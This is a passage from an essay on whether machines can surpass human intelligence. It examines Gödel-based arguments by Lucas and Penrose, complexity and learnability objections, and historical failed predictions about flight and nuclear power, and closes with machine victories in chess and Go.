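Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who thinks minds are machines, first specifies a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine, Lucas finds the Gödel sentence of the new one. The mechanist could also build in a procedure that produces Gödel sentences forever, since finding them is routine. But the procedure is itself a definite rule, so the enlarged machine still has a Gödel sentence that the procedure never produces. Adding randomness doesn't help the mechanist either. If the machine chooses at random only among valid steps, Gödel's theorem still applies to it, and if it also chooses among invalid ones, it is a poor model of reasoning.

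Turing had already answered an argument like this in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that we could feel superior only to the one machine "over which we have scored our petty triumph", never to all machines at once. Lucas quotes this and replies that he doesn't need to beat them all at once, because a model of the mind must be some particular machine and he can beat whichever one the mechanist picks. This is a fair answer to Turing's second point, but human error turned out to be a much bigger problem for Lucas.

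### Do we know that we are consistent?

Most critics attack the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine programmed with ordinary arithmetic can prove that as well as we can. To go further and conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and we generally can't know that about a machine complicated enough to resemble a human mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers both raised this problem before Lucas's article appeared.

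People have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed to him plain truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so Frege's system could prove its own Gödel sentence. That sentence was therefore false, because it states that the system can't prove it. A reader who applied Lucas's method before Russell's letter would have concluded that it was true.

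Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, which have no unprovable truths for Lucas to find. Lucas answers that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He says we drop a contradiction when we notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine could assert anything. He adds that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all.

These are good reasons to believe that people are mostly reasonable, but the argument needs more than that. Having to assume something doesn't make it true. A contradiction might also lie so deep in someone's beliefs that he never encounters it, and so never starts asserting everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* makes both points, and mentions that in some logics a contradiction doesn't imply everything. A person or machine that reasoned in one of these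 logics could be inconsistent and still be selective about what it accepts.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also objected that a person has to understand how a machine works to find its Gödel sentence, and a machine equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Even the 450-terabyte list of one brain's connections would take about 14 million years to read at one byte a second. If my mind were such a machine, I might never find my own Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. He may be right in principle, but a claim about what people could do with unlimited help is very different from the simple observation that we can see something a machine can't.

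C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Nobody concludes from this that Lucas lacks a kind of mind that the rest of us have, so a machine's inability to assert a sentence about itself doesn't obviously show that the machine lacks one.

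### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he gave a new version that doesn't depend on inspecting a particular machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the new version, following a summary by Chalmers.

Penrose argues by contradiction that no formal system captures all my mathematical reasoning. Suppose that some formal system F does. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound as well. So must F′, which is F with the extra assumption that I am F. A sound system is consistent, so I can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence. But I reached it by my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains both, so F′ can prove it.

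Chalmers thinks the weakest step is "I know that my reasoning is sound", and he argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. The sentence "I do not know that this sentence is true" creates a similar problem. If I knew it, it would be true, and then I wouldn't know it. So I don't know it. But I have now proved the sentence, and surely I know what I have proved. The puzzle depends on my being certain that whatever I know is true, and it arises whether or not I am a machine. If a claim to know one's own soundness causes contradictions in any mind, then the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no reason to reject the idea that I am F.

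It is also unclear whether mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Penrose replies that such errors can be corrected, and that he is concerned only with what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never makes clear what this means. Kempe's readers presumably thought his proof was unassailable. If the word applies only to results that will never turn out to be wrong, nobody can tell which results those are.

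The logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorem, and Penrose responded in 1996. Penrose went on to propose a speculative theory that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is probably too warm and floppy for such quantum effects to influence its neurons.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable, by people or by anything else. Lucas thinks Gödel privately believed that the second was false, which would make Gödel the first to hold Lucas's view. But the theorem doesn't establish which is true. There may well be equations that have no solutions, though nobody will ever be able to prove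 it.

### What a non-computable mind would be good for

Even if all these critics are wrong and the human mind does something no computer program can do, that wouldn't mean people will always outperform machines at actual tasks.

In his reply to Turing, Lucas writes that the issue is whether machines and minds are the same, not which is superior. He calls the question the machine can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial", and he expects machines to outdo human minds in many respects. His argument therefore allows for a machine that settles every open problem in mathematics and designs better medicines than any laboratory, but can't prove that one gigantic equation about itself has no solutions. AI systems already prove new theorems, and they don't need to prove their own Gödel sentences to do so.

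D. L. Boyer pointed out that a person will only ever say or write a finite amount, so a computer program could in principle contain all of it. Lucas replied that what matters is what a person could do, not just what he actually does. That is reasonable if the question is what a mind is, but a comparison of performance concerns only the finitely many tasks people really attempt. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a machine that does better than we do at every one of them.

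If people could reach truths that no program can, one would expect to see some sign of it in mathematics, for example in work on the "busy beaver" problem. The problem is to find, among all simple computing machines with a given number of internal states, the one that runs longest before stopping when started on a blank tape. No single program can solve this for every number of states. In 1989, researchers found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody proved that this was the record until 2024, when an online collaboration did so with a great deal of help from computers. People seem to make progress on such problems slowly, case by case, much as one would expect if they had no special access to the answers.

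The Gödel argument would also apply to brains if a computer could in principle calculate everything that happens in one. The brain would then correspond to a formal system, and the same reasoning would show that no brain can do what mathematicians do. Lucas and Penrose avoid this conclusion by denying that a computer could calculate everything that happens in a brain. Their argument therefore requires brains to be unlike every physical process that we know how to calculate.

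Lucas doesn't even rule out making a mind. Turing had suggested that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin to have ideas of its own. Lucas allows that this could happen, and says that people would then have a second way of bringing minds into the world, besides having children. He would just refuse to call the result a machine "within the meaning of the act", which doesn't settle whether it could outwit people.

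### Systems too complicated to model

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith offered a broader argument in 2021 and developed it in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. It doesn't rest on a single theorem but on what they take to be the limits of all existing mathematics. They also set machines a much lower standard than Lucas does. They borrow from the roboticist Rodney Brooks the idea that an intelligent agent should be able to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce, as a moth or a bee does. They argue as follows:

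1. An intelligent agent has to cope with open surroundings, such as a meadow or a city street.
2. These surroundings are complex systems, and so are the animals and people in them.
3. Engineers can build an agent only if they have a mathematical model of what it has to deal with. They can write the model themselves or have a computer derive it from data.
4. No mathematical model of a complex system is good enough for this.
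5. So engineers can't build an agent with even the intelligence of an insect, and human-level AI is out of the question.

They have three reasons for thinking that complex systems defeat mathematics. The first is that the relevant variables change. When a child learns to swim, her behaviour can vary in a new way, which a model with a fixed list of variables leaves out. The second is that complex systems are not ergodic, which means roughly that even a very long record of a system's past behaviour is not a fair sample of its future behaviour. If you watch children in a playground for a month, you will find patterns, but the children may abandon them tomorrow. The third is that a complex system's behaviour depends on its context. A housefly that flies competently around a garden behaves erratically when trapped behind a window pane.

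Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that engineers train neural networks instead of writing down equations for them, but they think the same difficulty arises. Training fits a model to a sample of data, and a sample from a system that never settles into a fixed pattern won't be representative. The trained machine will therefore eventually encounter something its data did not prepare it for.

They are right that complex systems can't be predicted exactly, and their point about samples explains some failures. KataGo, for example, lost to Pelrine because he used a tactic that had rarely come up in its games against itself. But coping with a system is much easier than predicting it, and a rough model may be good enough. A person can balance a broom on a finger without predicting exactly how it will move.

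How rough a model can be is a question for experiment, and the evidence so far is against Landgrebe and Smith. In 2021 they wrote that building a machine that could converse spontaneously for any length of time, as people do, was an unreachable goal, because recorded conversations could never be adequate training data. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to language models trained largely on recorded text. The models make some mistakes that no person would, as Landgrebe and Smith predicted, but they don't break down whenever a conversation takes a new turn. Landgrebe and Smith also gave the example of a self-driving car in dense traffic in downtown San Francisco, where a flock of birds might fly low across the road as a child ran after a ball. Since 2024, anyone there has been able to hail a driverless taxi. The taxis rely on detailed maps and sometimes need help from remote staff, and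 the mountain roads around Lake Tahoe, which Landgrebe and Smith also mentioned, are a harder test. Still, the taxis do much of what Landgrebe and Smith argued no engineer could make a machine do.

The argument would also rule out learning that we know happens. If unrepresentative data made learning impossible, a toddler could never learn to talk. She learns from a few years of overheard conversation, all of it produced by complex systems and none of it a fair sample of the conversations she will have as an adult. Similarly, natural selection acted only in past environments, but it produced animals that can deal with new ones. Crows evolved before there were cars, yet some of them drop nuts on roads for traffic to crack.

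Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a toddler is herself a complex system, with a drive to survive that nobody knows how to engineer. They do say this about evolution, and they add that imitating evolution would be harder than imitating intelligence directly. They may be right that both are difficult. But this reply attributes the difference to something in the toddler, so the alleged impossibility of learning from such data would no longer support their conclusion. They would need a separate argument that only living things can have whatever she has. A machine could also surpass people at intellectual tasks without being able to feed itself or reproduce, so it might fail their test for an insect and still be more intelligent than we are in the sense that matters here.

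### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Only one of these arguments rests on a new theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can make a human-like or human-level AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that such a machine is possible in principle, but they say this doesn't show that anyone could build one in practice.

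They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method that exists or ever will. She knows that a suitable program exists, and her task is to find one.

To make this precise, van Rooij and colleagues describe each situation s by a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. D is the probability distribution from which the examples come. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

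Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random choice of behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of them are human-like, n is 100, and the margin is 1/n². A random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so the program has to succeed 25.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's method only has to find such a program once in 10,000 attempts.

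The theorem is that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. At a billion steps a second, for example, a method that takes n² steps finishes a problem of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 40 trillion years. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, but nearly all computer scientists believe it.

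The proof starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given example strings of digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and promised that either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

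Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. They give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They run the method many times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and keep the best one. If that program does better than chance, some short program can predict the labels, and if it doesn't, probably none can. Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which nothing can do, so her method can't exist.

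They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" and will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it seems. They also say that engineers can't get round the theorem by modelling human abilities one at a time, because combining the models would itself be intractable.

### The two meanings of D

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because the meaning of D changes. Van Rooij and colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Dr Ingenia's problem, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer could sample from in a reasonable time. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with human behaviour. In that case it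 couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

The proof works if D can be any such distribution, but it then shows only that no method can learn *everything* that a fast program can compute, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is a very special case. For example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules, and their sentences mostly obey the rules of grammar.

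Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with another task. The proof doesn't depend on what the examples are about, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. Solving sudokus of every possible size is also intractable, as far as anyone knows, but many people can solve the ones in newspapers.

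Van Rooij and colleagues say that because they made everything easier for Dr Ingenia than it is for real engineers, the real problem must be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy replies that they made hers harder in one respect, because her method has to work on distributions that no real engineer will meet. He grants that limiting D to what a computer can sample from excludes some distributions, but it leaves countless others that look nothing like human behaviour.

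One might try to repair the proof by finding something unlearnable in human behaviour. For example, a person can scramble a message by hand using a procedure that nobody could work out from examples of the results. A machine that saw only the messages and the results would never learn to do the same. But Guerzhoy points out that people write down their working, and that a machine which saw the working might find the procedure much easier to learn. The procedure may also be available as published computer code. People don't learn it from examples of the results either, but from someone explaining it to them.

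Repairing the proof would also require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and a proof that no learning method is especially suited to it. Some other tasks do have such methods. The networks that first mastered ImageNet, for example, had a structure that suited photographs. There may be no such method for human behaviour, but nobody has proved it.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) also treats the proof as flawed, but it cites Guerzhoy, so it isn't really independent support. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

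Children are also a problem for the theorem. A child who grows up in Osaka comes to speak and behave like other people there after seeing a limited number of examples. If nobody could learn human behaviour from examples in a realistic time, she couldn't either. Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that children are born with brains already suited to the task. That is surely true, but Guerzhoy makes the same point about learning methods, and engineers can look for suitable methods too. Evolution is not a counterexample, because it produced human behaviour and never had to imitate it, so whatever our ancestors did counted as human-like by definition.

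Language models also seem to do what Dr Ingenia can't. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 words and word-pieces in a model's vocabulary could naturally come next in a text. A random choice would be natural 1 per cent of the time, so the theorem's standard is a little over 1 per cent. Models choose a natural continuation almost every time. A defender of the theorem could say that success with ordinary texts proves nothing, because intractability concerns what happens as situations become more complex without limit. But people don't deal with unlimited complexity either, so a machine could match them by doing as well as they do in situations of the size they can handle.

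A proof that machines can't learn to behave like us, even if correct, would not show that they can't surpass us. AlphaGo Zero played better than a network that had learned to predict human experts' moves. Behaving like a person may be the wrong thing to learn for the tasks where machines might outperform people most.

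## What do Kelvin and other failed predictions show?

Many scientists have doubted that machines could surpass people, though they did not claim that any theorem forbids it. A popular reply is that Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of his day, said heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and the Wright brothers flew one a few years later. People who make this reply argue that if Kelvin could be so wrong about aeroplanes, today's experts could be just as wrong about intelligent machines.

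### What Kelvin said

Kelvin probably never said "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible." Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Baron William Thomson Kelvin* lists the sentence as a misquotation with no known authentic source. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website at the University of St Andrews, includes it with the note "Speaking in 1895", but doesn't identify the place or anyone who heard him.

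Kelvin did write a letter on the subject to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who went up 300 feet in a basket chair hung from kites. Baden-Powell was trying to revive the Aeronautical Society, which had dwindled to three members, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity. On 8 December 1896 Kelvin told him that the kites were very interesting, but that "I have not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He expected no good results from the trials he had heard of and didn't want to join the society. The letter is three sentences long and gives no reason for his doubts.

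By 1902 Kelvin had lost faith in balloons too. In an interview published by an American newspaper on 26 April, he said that nobody could guide an airship across the Atlantic, because no motive power could drive a balloon through the air. "No balloon and no airplane will ever be practically successful," he said, but he gave no separate reason for doubting aeroplanes. Collier reads the interview aloud in the video *physicists don't know how planes work* and calls the paper the New York Advocate, though it seems to have been the Newark Advocate, from Ohio.

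His reason for dismissing airships was already out of date. Six months earlier, the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had won 100,000 francs by flying a powered airship around the Eiffel Tower. In 1919 a British airship crossed the Atlantic in both directions.

The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903, 600 days after the interview. This didn't strictly refute Kelvin, because their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds, which is hardly a practical success. Kelvin died in 1907, before the first regular airline service using aeroplanes opened on 1 January 1914, on a 21-mile route in Florida. But he had said "ever", so he was eventually wrong.

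Kelvin predicted that heavier-than-air flying machines would not work well enough in practice to be useful. He cited no law of nature against them, and he could hardly have claimed that physics forbids heavier-than-air flight, since birds are heavier than air.

Collier thinks Kelvin's doubts were understandable. The English engineer George Cayley built a glider that carried a person in the 1850s, and for the next fifty years enthusiasts kept promising that everyone would soon be flying. In each of those years, someone who bet that nobody would fly an aeroplane before the next Christmas would have won. Collier compares this to nuclear fusion, which people have been saying for decades is ten years away.

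### Newcomb's calculation

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave a proper argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He asked readers to imagine two flying machines of the same design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the volume, and therefore eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area, so each square metre of its wings must hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

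The geometry is correct, but the comparison leaves out speed. For wings of the same shape, held at the same angle,

lift ∝ wing area × speed²

so the larger machine can make up the difference by flying about 1.4 times as fast. For example, if a 10-kilogram model stays up at 20 kilometres an hour, a copy four times as long would weigh 640 kilograms and stay up at 40.

Flying faster takes more power. The copy weighs 64 times as much as the model and flies at twice the speed, so it needs about 128 times the power, or twice as much for every kilogram. Newcomb was right that flight gets harder with size, and he thought larger engines made it harder still by producing less power for their weight. There must be a size limit, but we can't tell from his argument whether it is the size of a beetle or an airliner without figures for real engines, which were improving quickly. Similarly, showing that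 intelligence has limits doesn't establish how high those limits are.

Newcomb also thought a flying machine would need a new metal. He wanted a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh only slightly more, but it would sag. The Wrights didn't need one, because they stretched cloth over wooden ribs and braced the wings with wire.

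He drew a similar lesson from animals. Insects fly easily, he said, but the largest flying animal is the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly has trouble flying after a large meal. But some extinct flying animals were larger than any that flew in 1901. The pterosaur *Quetzalcoatlus*, whose bones a student found in Texas in 1971, probably weighed 200 kilograms or more.

He also objected that a flying machine would drop "like a wounded bird" as soon as its engine failed. But an aeroplane can glide without its engine, and the Wrights learned to fly in gliders.

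In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights succeeded, Newcomb wrote that the twentieth century would quite likely see the natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. He denied only that people could fly with "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force", and thought he had shown this as completely as anyone could. By the time he included the argument in his 1906 book *Side-Lights on Astronomy*, the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing.

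### What the Wrights measured

Wilbur Wright lectured to engineers in Chicago in the same month that Newcomb's article appeared. The published lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, divided the difficulties into making wings, providing power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. Wright thought people had already partly solved the first two. They knew how to make wings that would hold up a machine if it went fast enough, and speed was the factor missing from Newcomb's comparison. The main obstacle was lack of practice. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer who died in a crash in 1896, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

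The Wrights were less sure about wings by the end of that year. Their 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from a standard formula:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet, and V is the speed in miles an hour. C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had used 0.005 for k since the eighteenth century. The brothers calculated from their own gliding results that k was closer to 0.0033. They also built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and measured the lift of up to 200 model wings.

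These measurements lowered the predicted lift by about a third. For a machine with 510 square feet of wing, a speed of 30 miles an hour, and a lift coefficient (C) of 0.5, the formula gives about 1,150 pounds of lift with the old constant and about 760 with the Wrights'. Their 1903 machine had wings of that area and weighed about 750 pounds with a pilot, so a designer who trusted the old constant could have made the wings a third smaller, which would have been too small to lift the machine.

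In 1902 the Wright brothers made more than 700 flights in a glider based on their new measurements, and they developed their powered machine from it. They had no complete theory of why a wing produces lift. Mathematicians were only beginning to develop one, and the brothers didn't use it. But they used a formula to decide what to measure, and they calculated the thrust of their propellers by treating each blade as a wing that travels in a circle, so they weren't working by blind trial and error.

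*Historical Perspective*, an essay about Newcomb, argues that he was right because the Wrights used principles of aerodynamics that had been unknown to physics. The brothers did learn new things, but they flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, without the new metal or new force that Newcomb had said was needed.

Like AI researchers, the Wright brothers built without a full theory. But they had the advantage that they could measure lift in pounds, and that everyone could agree on whether a machine had left the ground.

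### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had been the first to split atoms with a machine, made a similar mistake about nuclear power. In a speech on 11 September 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason. Physicists split atoms by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed or bounced off, so the process used far more energy than it released.

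The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed when he read a report of the speech in *The Times*. He later said that he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a London street. A nucleus repels protons because both are positively charged, but it doesn't repel neutrons, which have no charge. If some element released two neutrons every time it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

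Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, although he didn't know of any element that would work and spent years considering the wrong ones. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei split. Szilard then helped Enrico Fermi build the first reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942.

Rutherford was right that the method he knew would never be a useful source of power, but he wrongly concluded that no other method would be. Szilard refuted him by finding a method that his reasoning didn't cover, not by pointing out that eminent physicists had been wrong before. Szilard's method could still have failed if no suitable element had existed.

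### Clarke's law and the AI100 report

In 1962, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a general rule from cases like these. His first law is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but when he says it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". Clarke added that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. Kelvin was 77 when he gave his interview, Newcomb was 66 when he wrote his article, and Rutherford was 62.

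One could easily apply the law to the 2016 AI100 report, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell says this was, to his knowledge, the first time serious AI researchers had publicly taken this view. He compares it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

The comparison doesn't show that the researchers were wrong, though it makes them look foolish. Experts sometimes discover that their field's original goal can't be achieved. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and their successors correctly concluded that no chemical process can do it. Russell's better objection is that the report gave no evidence. If it had given any, Clarke's law wouldn't have answered that evidence.

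### The denials nobody remembers

A list of failed denials can't support Clarke's law. Suppose experts have declared 100 things impossible and were right about 90 of them. A writer can fill a chapter with the other 10. If the experts had been right about only 10 of the 100, the writer could pick the best 10 of the 90 failures and produce much the same chapter. The reader can't tell from the chapter whether experts are usually right or usually wrong.

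Correct predictions that something is impossible are also harder to notice than wrong ones. Newspapers report the day a wrong one fails, such as 17 December 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane. No single day proves a correct one right, because somebody might still do the thing later.

Newcomb's article contains a good example of a denial that hardly anyone remembers. In 1891 Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd, but the scientists were right, because explosions don't make rain.

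Kelvin's record looks better when it includes more than flight. In the same week as his interview, The Spectator (1902) reported that he expected wireless telegraphy across the oceans to succeed soon, and it did. In 1851 he wrote that no machine can move heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, and it still holds after 175 years. Refrigerators don't violate it, because they need outside power.

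But Kelvin's arguments from physics weren't always reliable. In 1897 he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, based on how long molten rock would take to cool. The real figure is about 4.5 billion. The laws he used were correct, but he assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior by conduction alone, when hot rock deep down also circulates slowly and carries heat with it. So even a denial based on good physics may contain a false assumption, and we have to check its assumptions to find out.

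Perpetual motion is the clearest case of a denial that has held up. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or solutions to three ancient problems in geometry, including squaring the circle. People have kept proposing both, and none has worked. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that the law of conservation of energy amounts to a prediction about every perpetual motion machine anyone will ever build.

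An inventor of a perpetual motion machine can also cite the story about flight. *Historical Perspective*, which recounts Newcomb's mistake, is hosted on a website named after Johann Bessler, who in the early eighteenth century exhibited a wheel that he said would turn forever. If one failed denial were evidence against the next, Newcomb's mistake would be as good a reason to believe in Bessler's wheel as in superintelligence.

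Newcomb himself warned against this inference. He wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is unsound reasoning about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. He was right about that, although he was wrong about flight. But his own reference class, things people have long sought and never found, was no better a guide. In 1901 it included both flying machines and perpetual motion machines, so it couldn't help anyone tell the two apart. Knowing that birds fly and that energy is conserved helped a great deal.

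### The promises that failed

AI researchers have also made embarrassing predictions, mostly about what machines would soon be able to do. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

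This list has the same problem as Clarke's, since nobody collects the modest predictions that came true. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a database of every AI prediction from 1950 to 2012 that two researchers could find online. Of its 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and those dates didn't converge. Experts agreed with each other hardly any more than non-experts did, with a standard deviation of 26 years compared with 27, excluding dates after 2100. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those whose dates hadn't yet passed.

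Nobody seems to have made a comparable collection of expert denials, which is what a fair test of Clarke's law would need.

Armstrong and colleagues think experts are bad at this task because they get almost no feedback. They also distinguish work that needs only effort and money from work that needs a new idea. A manager can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows how to estimate the second. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, and we can't tell from its age whether the proof will come next year or in 2200. Rutherford's obstacle was also of the second kind, and it lasted until Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If human-level AI needs new ideas, there is reason to doubt anyone who confidently predicts when it will arrive or confidently says it won't.

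The most instructive failure is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well planned, and its organisers knew as much about the subject as anyone. But one of the best computers of the time, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory, about enough to store 1,500 words of English. The organisers had seen computers do mathematics that few people could do, and had no reason yet to suspect that ordinary conversation would be much harder for a computer.

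Dreyfus, who had no background in the subject, judged AI's prospects much better. His 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He had noticed that early successes in AI led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues consider many of his criticisms remarkably prescient. He was not always right about machines, though, and he lost a game of chess to a computer in 1967.

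They recommend judging a prediction as if somebody else had made it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. This is good advice for Kelvin's interview, in which he said that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. People have quoted the prediction for a century because Kelvin made it, but his reasons were no better than an archbishop's would have been.

A missed deadline doesn't show that the goal is unreachable. Simon's twenty years ended in 1985, which refuted only his claim about the date. The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but gave no date for this, so the organisers' disappointing summer didn't refute it. More recently, forecasters have often expected progress to be slower than it was.

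### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Dreyfus also tried to explain why the promises kept failing. He compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. The man is closer to the moon than he was on the ground, but he can't get there by climbing. Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A program that does well on a simplified problem seems to have covered part of the distance to human intelligence, but the rest may require something completely different.

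This is a good objection to the view that early success guarantees eventual success. It doesn't show that any particular method will fail, because the early steps of a method that works can look as unimpressive as those of one that doesn't. In July 1901, two German meteorologists rose to 10,800 metres in a balloon, a height that no aeroplane would reach for about twenty years. That summer, the Wrights were gliding a few hundred feet at a time over the sand dunes of North Carolina, in a machine that produced a third of the lift they expected. Someone who judged by altitude would have backed the balloonists, but the gliding led to the aeroplane.

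An observer could have made a better prediction by asking what each group still lacked. The balloonists had no way to stay up without gas. The Wrights had identified their remaining problems and were finding ways to measure them. Likewise, a critic who applies Dreyfus's objection to an AI method has to say what the method lacks and why more work on it won't supply the missing piece.

The flight case therefore fairly answers the claim that machines will never surpass us because eminent scientists doubt it, or because seventy years of trying have failed. Shortly before aeroplanes flew, eminent scientists doubted they could, and long efforts to build one had failed. But the flight case isn't evidence that machines more intelligent than us are possible. In 1901 the best evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible was that birds did it, and the corresponding evidence about intelligence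 is the brain.

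## In what have machines already surpassed humans?

The brain shows that matter can be intelligent, and people can now test machines directly by giving a machine and a person the same task. How much the result means depends on the task and on who the person is.

Chess has the longest record. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. Six games is a small sample, and Kasparov played the last one badly, but later results were more convincing. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. For some years a strong player with a computer could still beat the computer alone, but the human now adds almost nothing.

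Go followed in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, and AlphaGo Zero soon surpassed AlphaGo. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best players alive, but each could play only one game. Today, a single language model can prove theorems, write software and carry on an argument.

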